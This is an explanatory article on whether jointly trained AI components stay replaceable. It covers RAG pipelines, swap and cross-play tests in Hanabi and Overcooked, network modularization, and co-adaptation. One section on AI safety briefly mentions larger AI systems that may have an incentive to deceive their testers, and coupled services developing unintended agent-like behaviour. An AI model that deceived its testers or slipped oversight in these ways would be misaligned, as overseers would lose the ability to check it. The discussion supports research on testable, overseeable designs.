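# Testing whether jointly trained AI components remain independently replaceable

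## Components, interfaces and what it means to be replaceable

Many AI systems consist of several learned parts that pass information to one another. For example, a search model finds documents and a language model uses them to write an answer, or one model plans steps and another carries them out. Developers can train the parts separately and then connect them, or train them together so that each adjusts to the others. Training them together can raise the system's score, but it can also make the parts so dependent on one another's peculiarities that none of them works well when another is replaced. Researchers have developed several tests of whether the parts of a trained system can still be replaced.

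*From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) surveys compound AI systems and writes each one as f(L, C, D), where L is a set of language models, C is a set of other components such as retrievers and tools, and D is the design that connects them. Replaceability concerns what happens when a member of L or C changes and D stays fixed.

### A retriever and a generator

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a convenient example because it has only two learned parts, an embedding model and a generator. Developers cut a document collection into chunks, and the embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. The same model turns each question into a vector, and the system picks the chunks whose vectors are closest to it in direction. The generator, a language model, receives the question and those chunks and writes the answer. In *A Comparison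 of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) built four such pipelines over 29.9 million chunks of Wikipedia. Each combined a small embedding model (MiniLM or MPNet) with a generator of seven or eight billion parameters (Mistral or LLaMA-3), which received five chunks per question.

The retriever and the generator are *components*, meaning separately identifiable learned parts of a larger system. The *interface* is the place where one component's output becomes another's input, and the form that output takes. Here it is five passages of English text inside a prompt, but in other systems it might be labels, scores or hidden states (the vectors of numbers inside a neural network). The RAG pipeline also has a vector interface, between the question vector and the stored document vectors. A question vector from MiniLM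 is useless for searching an index that MPNet produced, although both models output lists of numbers.

An *interface contract* specifies what may cross the interface and what it means, independently of any particular pair of components. For the pipeline above, it could require five passages, copied unaltered from Wikipedia, in descending order of relevance to the question. A short script can check that there are five passages and that they are unaltered, but not how relevant they are.

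Contracts in use tend to cover only what a script can check. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) describes a robotics platform whose contracts fix how software constructs a component, what data structure adjacent components exchange, who manages resources over the component's lifetime, and where developers may extend it. Its documentation acknowledges that this does not guarantee compatibility in meaning, since two objects that fit the same registry may still use different tensor shapes or define a time step differently. Bagheri (2026), in *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, proposes a more demanding contract for hidden states, in which a public document defines the space of permitted messages, what they mean, when they are valid, and the obligations of the components that produce and consume them, all before anyone trains a model.

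### Where software gets its replaceable parts

The idea of a contract comes from software engineering. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small program that takes lines of text and prints every rotation of every line in alphabetical order. The first design followed the flowchart, with one module for each processing step, and all the modules read shared tables that packed four characters into each machine word. In the second, each module hid one design decision from the others. Only the line-storage module depended on how characters were stored in memory, and the other modules called it to get a character by its line, word and position. Changing how characters were packed meant rewriting every module in the first design but only one in the second.

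Two of his side remarks matter for learned systems. He noted that both designs could in principle produce identical running programs, so they need not differ in performance. He also found a fault in his preferred design that shows how unnecessary guarantees in an interface limit the possible substitutes. The interface specified the order of the rotations, though no other module needed that order, and this ruled out an otherwise good implementation that would have produced them already alphabetized.

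Liskov and Wing (1994), in *A Behavioral Notion of Subtyping*, require that any property provable of objects of a general type also hold for objects of the type that stands in for it. Matching inputs and outputs is not enough. Suppose a program relies on a set that only grows, and someone replaces it with a set that also permits deletion. Every call still runs, but an item the program counted on may be gone. Tatlock (2016), in *Subtypes and Subclasses*, says that if type B is to substitute for type A, code written against A's specification should work correctly when it receives a B.

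All of this assumes that components have specifications, and learned components seldom do. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021) contrast a tax program with an image-captioning system. A computed deduction is right or wrong, and if each module of the tax program is right for its inputs, so is the tax return. Nobody can write down what makes a caption correct, which is why developers turned to machine learning. Developers judge a caption model by how well it fits a sample of examples, and Kästner, Kang and Apel note that fit "does not compose nicely". They also concede that most real software specifications are informal or missing, but a programmer could in principle write one on demand.

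*Specifications* (Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues, 2024) describes the same gap in systems made of language models, where the specification is often a natural-language prompt and therefore ambiguous. Schemas that force a model to emit well-formed data help, but mostly with syntax. The gap is one reason upgrading one part can make a whole system worse. It also means that nobody can prove from a learned substitute's documentation that it is acceptable, so the evidence has to come from scores, which depend on how the components were trained.

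### Independent, sequential and joint training

Under *independent training*, each component learns from its own data and its own objective. Lawton and colleagues tuned the retriever on questions paired with passages that the dataset marks as relevant, and separately tuned the generator to produce correct answers. Their version is not perfectly independent, because they trained the generator on passages found by an untuned retriever. Under *sequential training*, one component stays frozen while another learns to work with it. In their two-phase variant, the generator learns first with the retriever frozen, then the retriever learns with the generator frozen. *Joint training* adjusts both at once against a shared objective.

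Joint training optimizes every component for the end task. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes this as a major advantage, because the retriever learns to fetch text that leads to correct answers, not just text that is vaguely related. Joint training also removes the need for relevance labels. In the comparison by Lawton and colleagues, however, the strategies performed similarly. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference on two question-answering datasets, averaged over the four pipelines.

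| Training | HotPotQA | PopQA | Hours of tuning (HotPotQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Independent | 29.3 | 40.6 | 27.4 |
| Two-phase | 30.0 | 41.0 | 61.0 |
| Joint (RAG-Sequence) | 29.1 | 41.4 | 49.2 |
| Joint (RAG-Token) | 29.5 | 41.6 | 49.3 |

These scores don't show whether the components are replaceable, because each jointly trained retriever was tested only with the generator it had trained with. As with Parnas's two designs, systems can perform equally well and have very different internal structures.

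The way joint training can create dependence is visible in the objective itself. RAG-Sequence treats the pipeline as one probability model. Write x for the question, y for the correct answer, z for a retrieved document, A for the retriever and B for the generator:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p_A(z | x) · p_B(y | x, z)

Training raises log p(y | x). Let s_z be the score the retriever gives document z before a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of log p(y | x) with respect to s_z is

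w_z − p_A(z | x), where w_z = p_A(z | x) · p_B(y | x, z) / p(y | x).

The weight w_z is the share of the correct answer's probability that comes from document z. The document's score therefore goes up exactly when this particular generator assigns the correct answer a higher probability given that document than it does on average over the documents. The expression has no term for relevance, which is the property the contract specifies.

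In an invented example, a question asks who directed a film. The retriever gives probability 0.5 each to a paragraph that names the director in a sentence and a table that lists the name in a column. Generator B is better with tables, and produces the right answer with probability 0.6 from the table and 0.2 from the paragraph. The weights are therefore 0.75 for the table and 0.25 for the paragraph, so the update raises the retriever's probability for the table and lowers it for the paragraph. The generator's own gradient uses the same weights, so the table counts three times as much as the paragraph in its training. This makes the generator even better with tables, and the next round pushes further in the same direction.

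Now suppose that after training the retriever returns the table with probability 0.9 and, for simplicity, that the generator is unchanged. The system answers correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56, up from 0.40. Another generator, B', answers correctly with probability 0.1 from tables and 0.6 from paragraphs. It would have scored 0.35 with the original retriever, which returned each equally often, but it scores 0.15 with the tuned one. Training made the retriever work better with B and worse with B', although no training step was a mistake.

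Shared reward can go further and produce a code that belongs to the pair alone. Imagine two components that exchange short messages and receive one common reward. When a message leads to a good action, reinforcement learning makes both the message and the response to it more likely. Suppose some permutation σ of the messages relabels everything the sender emits, and the receiver applies the reverse relabelling before it acts. The behaviour of the whole is unchanged, so the reward is too:

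J(σ∘A, B∘σ⁻¹) = J(A, B)

Here J is the system's score. The reward does not favour the labelling that the contract prescribes over any other, so two training runs may settle on different labellings because of random differences in initialization. Each run's sender and receiver would then do well together, but a sender from one run would fail to communicate with a receiver from the other.

That argument concerns what the objective permits. How often this happens in real systems has to be measured, and it probably depends heavily on the interface. A retriever that can only quote Wikipedia can convey information only through its choice and order of passages, whereas a hidden state with thousands of dimensions can carry much more. Components that start from a pretrained language model also share a language from the outset, which may keep them close to its ordinary meanings.

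### A definition

Let J(A, B) be the average score of the system made of A and B over a stated distribution of tasks. Choose a class 𝓑 of possible substitutes for B and a tolerance e. Then B is *replaceable* within tolerance e, relative to 𝓑, if

J(A, B') ≥ J(A, B) − e for every B' in 𝓑,

with A left exactly as it was. The definition for A is the mirror image, and one may hold without the other. A generator may cope with any sensible retriever while its retriever suits no other generator.

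J has to be the score of the whole system, because a component's own metric can improve while the system's score gets worse. *Improving End-to-End Training of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Models via Joint Stochastic Approximation* (2025) found this with an existing training method, VRAG. On two datasets, VRAG produced a better retriever than ordinary RAG training but worse generated answers.

The detailed results of Lawton and colleagues show how much the verdict depends on the other choices. Let A be the untuned MiniLM retriever and B the LLaMA-3 generator after tuning on HotPotQA, a pair that scores 29.9. Mistral, tuned in the same way on what the untuned retriever finds, scores 26.8 in its place, a loss of 3.1 points. Mistral without tuning scores 5.5, a loss of 24.4. So B is replaceable within 5 points if the class contains only these two tuned generators, and nowhere near it if the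 class admits the untuned one. Tighten the tolerance to 2 points and B fails even in the narrow class. On PopQA the corresponding loss between the tuned generators is 3.7 points, so a tolerance of 3.5 gives a pass on one dataset and a failure on the other. (The PopQA generators had their tuning on PopQA, so this compares recipes and not identical weights.)

A replacement test needs a rule about retraining. Tuning the substitute on A's output before the test is legitimate, but it limits the class of substitutes to components already trained on A's output. If A is retrained too, the test compares J(A, B) with the score of a rebuilt system, and almost any competent part would pass. The time needed for retraining is still worth knowing, and it can differ widely between components. On HotPotQA, with eight GPUs, tuning MiniLM alone on relevance labels took 1.5 hours, while tuning the LLaMA-3 generator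 took 21.8 hours. A trained adapter between two frozen components is an intermediate case, and anyone who reports a result with one should say so.

A component can also meet the definition trivially. If a generator answers from memory and ignores the retrieved passages, every retriever is replaceable. Every component is also replaceable if J(A, B) is close to zero.

The condition "for every B'" is hard to test because an experiment tries only a handful of substitutes, while the class may be unlimited. A contract could close that gap. In Bagheri's account, the contract defines a set of valid messages for each intended meaning s. A conforming producer always emits a message from the right set. A strongly conforming consumer gives the required output for *every* message in that set, and for every further computation the contract allows. Any conforming producer then works with any strongly conforming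 consumer, so nobody needs to test the pairs. This is similar to Liskov and Wing's requirement, applied to hidden states.

Researchers can rarely establish that learned components are replaceable, because there may be no efficient way to test whether a message is valid. Bagheri claims only observed compatibility for the models, messages and tasks in the experiments, which begin with very small Transformers (two blocks, width 16) on a retrieval task of 192 cases. The experiments showed that a model can be competent at its own task without its messages working in another model.

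### Why the question matters for AI safety

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that general intelligence could come from a growing collection of AI services, rather than from one self-improving agent. Each service would have a bounded task, and developing new services would be one such task. He draws on software practice, where functions and interfaces define an architecture, and calls modularity and abstraction perhaps its most fundamental principles. Modularity helps safety because developers can test components as well as the whole system, and reuse stable, well-tested ones for new purposes. They can also test a component apart from any larger system that might have its own goals and an incentive to deceive.

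Drexler wrote that end-to-end, or joint, training tends to produce black boxes, and that if it scaled to very broad systems, the functions of components might no longer be identifiable or separable. He did not expect it to scale that way, because he thought broad competence is best built from focused competences. He also warned that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and called for further study of how to avoid it.

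His argument concerns components that developers can identify, test and re-use. Replaceability is a stricter property, and its link to these is an inference. A component can be identifiable and still work only with the partner it was trained with. It then can't be re-used with other partners, and passing a test in isolation is weaker evidence about the assembled system, where the component may be using signals that the contract does not cover.

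Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that Drexler's arrangement would survive competition. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he pointed out that many complex tasks do not split neatly. Writing his reply, for example, required him to keep and revise a holistic impression of Drexler's ideas, and he could not see how one service would pass that impression to another. He objected to requiring that humans specify the modules' roles and interfaces, or even understand them, though not to modular AI itself. He thought this requirement would be "very uncompetitive" with learning the roles and interfaces freely, because people aren't smart enough to know what the best internal representations look like. Yet Drexler's model needs each service to perform a specific, known task. Otherwise, Ngo wrote, one could call each lobe of the human brain a service, and the combination would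 be unsafe in all the usual ways.

This dispute is partly about how much performance is lost by using a fixed, legible interface. The RAG comparison supports Drexler's side a little, since independently tuned components came within about a point of jointly tuned ones across a plain-text interface. But it covers short-answer questions and a single pass over the training data, and Ngo was writing about far harder work. The dispute is also about whether interfaces that emerge from joint training are specific to the pair of components that learned them. They need not be, since separate training runs could converge on much the same convention. In that case, Ngo could be right about competitiveness, and developers could still exchange components and test them separately.

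## Swap tests: exchanging components between systems

In a *swap test*, developers exchange components between separate training runs and score the results to check whether the runs converged on the same convention. The test doesn't require inspecting the components' internals, so the same procedure works for a retriever and a generator, two players on a team, or a language model and the software around it.

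1. Train the whole system several times from scratch, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes such things as the initial weights. With S runs there are S versions of each component, A₁ to A_S and B₁ to B_S.
2. Freeze every component.
3. Connect each A to each B, and score all S × S systems on the same tasks.
4. Subtract the average score of the mixed pairs from the average score of the matched pairs.

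The scores form a *pairing matrix*. Here is an invented one for three runs, with the matched pairs on the diagonal.

| | B₁ | B₂ | B₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 90 | 60 | 55 |
| A₂ | 62 | 88 | 58 |
| A₃ | 64 | 61 | 92 |

The matched pairs average 90 and the mixed pairs average 60, so the *swap gap* is 30. In general,

gap = (1/S) Σ_i J(A_i, B_i) − (1/(S(S−1))) Σ_{i≠j} J(A_i, B_j)

The gap is an average, but replaceability is defined by the worst substitute. Replacing B₁ with B₃ alongside A₁ lowers performance by 35 points, and replacing A₃ with A₁ alongside B₃ lowers it by 37. With a tolerance of 30 points, neither component is replaceable, even though the average loss is exactly 30.

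A large gap may mean that the components have come to depend on their training partners' conventions, or that one of them is bad at its task. When the interface is a hidden state, a swap can also fail just because the two networks represent the same information in different coordinates. A small trained conversion layer might fix that mismatch.

### Cross-play in Hanabi

Researchers in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning have developed the swap test furthest. Their components are players on a team, which learn by trial and error from a single shared reward. They call the matched score *self-play* and the mixed score *cross-play*. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem behind most of this work, which is how to build an agent that cooperates with a partner it has never met when the two designers may agree only on a training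 method.

They illustrate it with a lever game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers, without talking, and win a point if they choose the same one. If all the levers are alike, they can only guess, and they match a tenth of the time. If one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1, agents that train together settle on one of the nine levers that still pay 1 and collect the full point every time. Which of the nine they settle on varies by chance between training runs, so agents from different runs match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. They would have earned 0.9 if both had chosen the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out.

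Hanabi, a cooperative card game, is a richer version of the same problem. Players see everyone's cards except their own and share a limited supply of hints (hinting "blue" points out all the blue cards in a partner's hand). They try to build five stacks in order, one for each colour, for at most 25 points, and three wrong plays end the game. The contract for a colour hint is that the cards have that colour, but a pair that trains together can attach any further meaning to it. In one mixed pair that Hu and colleagues examined, an agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Self-play does not prevent such mismatches, because a private code built on colours earns the same reward under any permutation of the colours.

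Other-Play changes the training so that such codes stop paying. In every practice game, each player sees the colours under its own random permutation, so one player's blue may be the other's red. If π¹ and π² are the two players' policies and φ is a random relabelling, training maximizes

E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where self-play would maximize J(π¹, π²). A code such as "blue means play your first card" now fails in most games, because the partner sees some other colour.

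Hu and colleagues compared four training methods. The first was SAD (Simplified Action Decoder), at the time the best reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. The second added an auxiliary task (AUX), in which the network predicts whether a card is playable or discardable. The other two added Other-Play (OP) to each of these. For each method they trained twelve agents, three seeds for each of four network architectures, and ran 10,000 games for every pairing. The last column below is the difference between the first two.

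| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Swap gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| SAD + OP | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| SAD + AUX + OP | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

Anyone who looked only at self-play would consider the four methods equivalent. In cross-play, SAD agents score almost nothing.

In the full matrix, the researchers ordered the twelve agents by architecture, so the agents in each three-by-three block along the diagonal differ only by seed. With SAD + OP, the block with the simplest network cooperated almost perfectly. As the networks grew more complicated, different strategies emerged and cross-play scores fell. The average of 15.32 therefore combines pairs that work very well with pairs that hardly work at all. It also mostly measures swaps across architectures, since only 24 of the 132 mixed entries pair agents with the same architecture.

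One agent can change the average cross-play score a great deal. When Hu and colleagues removed the worst of the twelve SAD + AUX agents, the average rose from 17.65 to 21.09. That agent took part in 22 of the 132 mixed pairings, and it must have averaged only about half a point in them to lower the overall average that much. It still played well with itself, since the twelve agents averaged 24.09 in self-play with a standard error of 0.03.

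Other-Play also fails to discourage some conventions that hurt cross-play. The worst partner for the best SAD + OP agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". That convention stays the same however the colours are permuted, so random relabelling never penalizes it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) looked for a wider set of relabellings by learning transformations of what agents see and do that leave a good team's score unchanged. In Hanabi, five agents trained with the 120 permutations of colour averaged 8.61 in cross-play, and five trained with eleven learned transformations averaged 21.64. Both groups scored just under 24 in self-play.

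### A ladder of substitutes

A swap test shows only how a system performs with the substitutes that were tried. These can come from a different random seed, another implementation of the same method, another training algorithm, or people who had no part in the design. Each usually takes more resources to test than the one before and is closer to what happens when someone replaces part of a working system.

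Swapping between seeds takes the least effort. Hu and colleagues argue that agents that can't cooperate with other runs of their own method are unlikely to cooperate with anything else, let alone people, so a failure is informative. A pass is weaker evidence, because all the seeds may have learned the same habit. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. If every seed happens to learn "always rotate clockwise", cross-play scores are high, but the agents may still fail with a partner who goes the other way. The paper therefore also pairs agents from different algorithms.

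Swap tests can also vary the implementation, since two teams working from the same published method will write different code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether this matters for Other-Play. They built it on IPPO, a standard algorithm in which each player learns separately, and used Yokai, a cooperative game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. The 22 implementations differed in network type, exploration reward, learning-rate schedule, weight initialization and several other details that published method descriptions often leave open. Each was trained with 8 seeds, for a total of 176 policies, and a single seed took up to nine hours on a GPU. They discarded 11 implementations whose average self-play score was below 5 points.

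For the remaining 11, cross-play averaged 4.89 between seeds of the same implementation (95% confidence interval 4.61 to 5.17) and 4.85 between different implementations (4.75 to 4.94). Changing the code thus lowered the average by only 0.04 beyond the loss from changing the seed. If the two averages are independent, the true difference is roughly between −0.25 and 0.33, so the experiment rules out a large effect but not a small one.

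The result supports the usual practice of testing with seeds alone, within limits that Wolski and colleagues acknowledge: one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method. Their implementations also came from a single team that varied a list of known details. Two groups that never spoke would probably differ in ways nobody thought to put on a list. (Jakob Foerster is an author of both this paper and the original Other-Play paper, so replication by an unconnected group would be useful.)

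Comparing two Hanabi papers gives some evidence of larger differences. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) also trained SAD agents and found an average cross-play score of 14.12, against 2.52 in the Other-Play paper. The Other-Play experiment mixed four architectures, which may explain part of the gap. Nobody paired the two sets of agents, so this doesn't contradict the Yokai result, but it does mean that a cross-play score depends on the implementation as well as the algorithm.

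Yu and colleagues also swapped agents across algorithms. They trained ten seeds with each of three algorithms, SAD, IQL and VDN, and scored all 900 pairings of the 30 agents. SAD agents averaged 14.12 with other SAD agents and 11.32 with agents from the other two algorithms. IQL agents dropped less, from 13.55 to 12.39. VDN agents did better with agents from the other two algorithms (9.97) than with other VDN seeds (7.70), so the ladder is only a rough guide to difficulty.

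The new partner's similarity to the old one was a better predictor of success. For each pairing, Yu and colleagues measured how often the new partner would have made the same move as the agent's training partner, given the same history of play. For each algorithm, the correlation between this agreement and the cross-play score was between 0.87 and 0.91. The finding also suggested a way to improve cross-play. When they replaced a fifth of the training partner's moves with random alternatives late in training, VDN's score with other seeds rose from 7.70 to 11.38.

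Yu and colleagues point out that pairing across algorithms also has a weakness, because a handful of algorithms may not represent all the ones somebody might use.

Human partners are the most demanding swap test that researchers have tried. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, and had each of them play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a published self-play agent. To reduce the role of luck, different people played the same decks with the two agents. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The self-play agent had looked fairly replaceable in tests with agents that differed from it only in random seed, scoring 20.99 with them and 23.99 with itself, but those tests had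 missed most of its dependence on familiar partners.

Jha and colleagues ran a larger study, in which 80 people played Overcooked on two kitchen layouts. They sampled an agent with a different seed for each round, so that the results would reflect the training method rather than a single agent. Their own agents had trained on a huge variety of kitchens that excluded those two layouts. These agents scored lower on the two layouts than agents trained with a rival method, E3T, but people rated them as better partners and they bumped into people less often. Which agent is the better substitute therefore depends on whether J counts only the dishes delivered. It also depends on the tasks, because on 100 new layouts the E3T agents earned no reward, even when paired with partners trained by the same method.

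### Controls

A component that never learned its task can create a gap on its own. If each component added its own contribution to the score, differences in quality would cancel out, because every component has equal weight in the matched and mixed averages. In most systems, though, one bad component makes the whole pair fail. Suppose three runs are interchangeable and score 90 in every combination, while a fourth run learned nothing and every pair that includes one of its components scores 5. The matched pairs average 68.75 and the mixed pairs 47.5, a gap of 21.25, although no component depends on its partner. If all the runs had failed, the gap would be near zero and the components would appear to pass the test.

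This is why Wolski and colleagues discarded implementations with low self-play before comparing anything. The filter has to use matched scores only. Dropping a component because it does badly in mixed pairs, like the solitary SAD + AUX agent, removes evidence of the dependence that the test is supposed to find. Half of the implementations failed the filter, so the Yokai result applies only to teams that had already made the method work.

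A new training method can also narrow the gap mainly by making matched teams worse. In a version of Overcooked, Muglich and colleagues found that ordinary agents averaged 162.33 in self-play and 6.74 in cross-play, while agents trained with the learned transformations averaged 27.81 and 15.8. The gap shrank from about 156 points to 12, and cross-play scores more than doubled, but self-play scores fell by about five sixths. Reports of a swap gap should therefore include both the self-play and cross-play averages.

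Cross-play scores are hard to interpret without the matched scores, as the results of Yu and colleagues on Other-Play show. In their Hanabi experiments, adding Other-Play lowered cross-play for all three algorithms (SAD, for example, fell from 14.12 to 11.35), whereas Hu and colleagues had found that it raised cross-play. Yu and colleagues trained every method for the same 500 epochs. Other-Play may learn more slowly, in which case the agents were worse players, or it may have failed to make them compatible. Their table of results lists only mixed-pair scores, which can't distinguish between the two explanations.

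#### Enough seeds

Cross-play scores tend to cluster in groups instead of spreading around an average, because two agents either share a convention or don't. For ordinary IPPO agents in Hanabi, Muglich and colleagues report a mean cross-play score of 4.02 and a median of 0.12. Most pairs scored almost nothing and a few scored much better, so the mean isn't typical of either group.

An experiment with too few seeds can miss the incompatible groups. If training settles on one of two conventions with equal probability, three seeds will all land on the same one in a quarter of experiments, and those experiments will show no gap. With eight seeds, this happens in one of 128 experiments. But if 80% of runs settle on one convention, eight seeds will still all agree about 17% of the time. Wolski and colleagues chose eight seeds as a compromise between this problem and the cost of training.

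#### Pairings that share a seed

Eight seeds form 28 pairs, but these are not independent measurements, because each seed appears in seven pairs and one odd seed affects all seven. A confidence interval that treats the pairs as independent is too narrow. Wolski and colleagues used an estimator in which each seed enters only one pairing per implementation, so eight seeds give four pairs that share no seeds.

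Wolski and colleagues found a case where they thought this would matter. In one implementation, three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest, and with full pairing at least one of those three would appear in 18 of the 28 pairs. They worried that this would make the implementation look worse than it is. That worry seems doubtful, because a randomly drawn pair has the same 18 in 28 chance of containing a weak seed whether seeds are fully paired or each paired once. Pairing each seed once does correct the interval, which then reflects the small number of independent runs behind the average.

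### Retraining after the exchange

The experimenter also has to decide before the test whether any part of the system may be trained after the swap. This question arises in software engineering research on dividing trained neural networks into reusable parts. Researchers split a classifier that recognizes, say, ten classes of image into ten *modules*, each containing the weights needed to recognize one class. They then build new classifiers by selecting some of the modules (reuse) or by substituting a module from another network (replacement).

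One such method, MwT, normally retrains the new classifier after assembling it. In *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*, Ngo, Hassan and colleagues (2024) argue that this "conceals the actual quality" of the modules, though they accept that it may improve accuracy in practice. (This is Tuan Ngo, not the Richard Ngo who replied to Drexler.) They therefore compared several methods without retraining. Their own method, MODA, trains the network so that images of different classes activate different hidden units. Each class's module then consists of the units that are active for at least 90% of that class's training images. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of classifiers assembled from modules of one type of network (VGG16) on a dataset with 10 classes and another with 100.

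| Source of the modules | 10 classes | 100 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided network, for comparison | 95.2 | 78.2 |
| MODA | 94.5 | 78.2 |
| GradSplitter | 94.7 | 47.3 |
| INCITE | 73.8 | 39.0 |
| MwT, without its usual retraining | 47.9 | 6.8 |

MwT's network scored 90.55% on the ten classes before it was divided, so most of the accuracy loss came from cutting and recombining it. Retraining would have hidden this loss, because a network can learn ten classes from almost any reasonable starting weights.

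Reuse is an easier test than a swap because all the modules come from the same training run. Modules can also pass it trivially if each one keeps nearly all of the original network. In some MODA experiments with another type of network, ResNet18, on subsets of the ImageNet photo collection, each module contained 98% or 99% of the original weights. Combining such modules nearly restores the original network, so its high accuracy is weak evidence of modularity. The VGG16 results are better evidence because its modules held between 2% and 9% of the weights.

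The replacement experiments are closer to a real swap. Ngo and colleagues took a small, poorly trained network and replaced its output for one class with that of a module from a stronger, separately trained network. The networks had trained on different sets of classes, so their scores were not on the same scale. To correct this, the researchers froze both networks and trained a small *calibration layer* on top for a few epochs. Accuracy on the replaced class rose by an average of 10.11 points when the weak network was overfitted and 13.97 points when it was underfitted.

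They also ran an older procedure, CNNSplitter, which substitutes the output directly. With the same modules, it gained 0.9 and 0.31 points. The result for these modules therefore depends almost entirely on whether the test allows a small trained layer. That layer learns from examples of every class the weak network handles, so it might improve an underfitted network without any new module. Adding the same layer to the weak network without changing its modules would test this.

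Earlier work shows how much the origin of the modules matters. *Decomposing a Recurrent Neural Network into Modules for Enabling Reusability and Replacement* (Imtiaz, Batole and colleagues, 2022) divided recurrent networks, which process text one word at a time, and recombined the resulting modules without retraining. Accuracy was on average 2.38% lower for reuse and 7.16% lower for replacement than in networks trained from scratch for the same job. On translation tasks, scores rose slightly in both cases.

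In *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, Pan and Rajan (2021) compared reusing image-classifier modules within a dataset and across datasets. Reuse within a dataset raised accuracy by 2.5%, and reuse across datasets lowered it by 7.63%. Modules from different datasets had never learned to tell each other's classes apart. Pan and Rajan proposed retraining the modules to address this, but they don't say in their summary of results whether they measured the 7.63% loss before or after retraining. If they measured it after, the modules were worse before retraining than the figure suggests, and the figure isn't comparable with the losses that Imtiaz and colleagues report.

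## Co-adaptation: measuring how far components depend on each other

*Co-adaptation* is one of several reasons a mixed pair can score badly. A component is co-adapted when its usefulness depends on features of its training partner that the contract does not mention. Examples are a retriever that ranks tables first because its own generator reads tables well, and a Hanabi agent whose colour hints have a private meaning. Co-adaptation can also occur without a private code. As Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, agents that train together determine which situations they encounter. A new partner leads to unfamiliar situations, in which neural networks often behave unpredictably.

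Three other problems can look like co-adaptation in a swap test. The substitute may be weaker, it may have specialized in a different task (like the modules that Pan and Rajan combined across datasets), or the two components may hold the same information in different formats. A weak substitute needs to be replaced with a better one, while a specialized one needs training on the right task.

### Dropout and the origin of the term

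The term "co-adaptation" became common in neural network research with *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), which studied co-adaptation between single hidden units. A large network can fit a small training set in many ways, and in most of them the units are tuned to one another on those examples. Such a unit is "only helpful in the context of several other specific feature detectors", and the network tends to fail on new data.

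Hinton and colleagues' remedy for co-adaptation was dropout. For each training example, dropout leaves out every hidden unit with probability 0.5, so no unit can depend on another being present. At test time the network uses all its units, with their outgoing weights halved because twice as many are active. On 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, the best published result for an ordinary network without extra tricks was 160 errors. Dropout reduced this to about 130, and to about 110 when it also removed a fifth of the pixels. Hinton and colleagues compared dropout to a theory of sexual reproduction in which mixing genes breaks up sets that work only together. Yu and colleagues' method of replacing a fifth of a Hanabi partner's moves with random ones works on a similar principle.

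Hinton and colleagues did not measure co-adaptation directly. They inferred it from dropout's lower error rate and from the first-layer features, which looked like pen strokes with dropout and were hard to interpret without it. But they also describe dropout as an efficient way to average a huge number of networks, and averaging lowers error whether or not the units were co-adapted.

### Freezing part of a network

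Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) came across a more direct measurement in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, while investigating at which layer a network's features stop being general and become specific to its task.

1. They split the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection at random into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half.
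2. They copied the first n layers of the B network into a new network and froze them.
3. They initialized the remaining layers at random and trained those on B again. They called this network BnB.
4. They repeated this with the copied layers free to learn as well (BnB⁺).
5. They also copied and froze the first n layers of the *A* network and trained the rest on B (AnB).
6. They did all this for every n from 1 to 7.

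The original B network classified 62.5% of test images correctly. BnB matched it when n was 1 or 2 and did worse when n was between 3 and 6. The drops were largest at 4 and 5, and accuracy was nearly back to the original level at 6 and 7. BnB⁺ stayed close to the original at every n.

The drop in BnB probably occurred because gradient descent, training only the upper layers, could not find a set that worked as well with the frozen layers as the originals, which had trained alongside them. Yosinski and colleagues called the lost relationship "fragile co-adapted features". Specialization can't explain the drop, because the frozen layers had learned the same task from the same images. The frozen layers weren't weak, since they had supported 62.5% accuracy with their original upper layers. A format mismatch is also unlikely, because the new upper layers trained on exactly the output that the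 frozen layers produce.

"How transferable are features in deep neural networks?" uses BnB as a control to divide up the losses in AnB. The first two layers transferred from A to B almost perfectly, the third slightly less well, and layers 4 to 7 clearly worse. For n from 3 to 5, most of the loss also appeared in BnB, so the paper attributes it to lost co-adaptation. For n of 6 and 7, BnB's performance had nearly recovered, and specialization explained most of the loss. The evidence at each layer is thin, because the experiments used only four random splits and each network took 9.5 days to train on a GPU.

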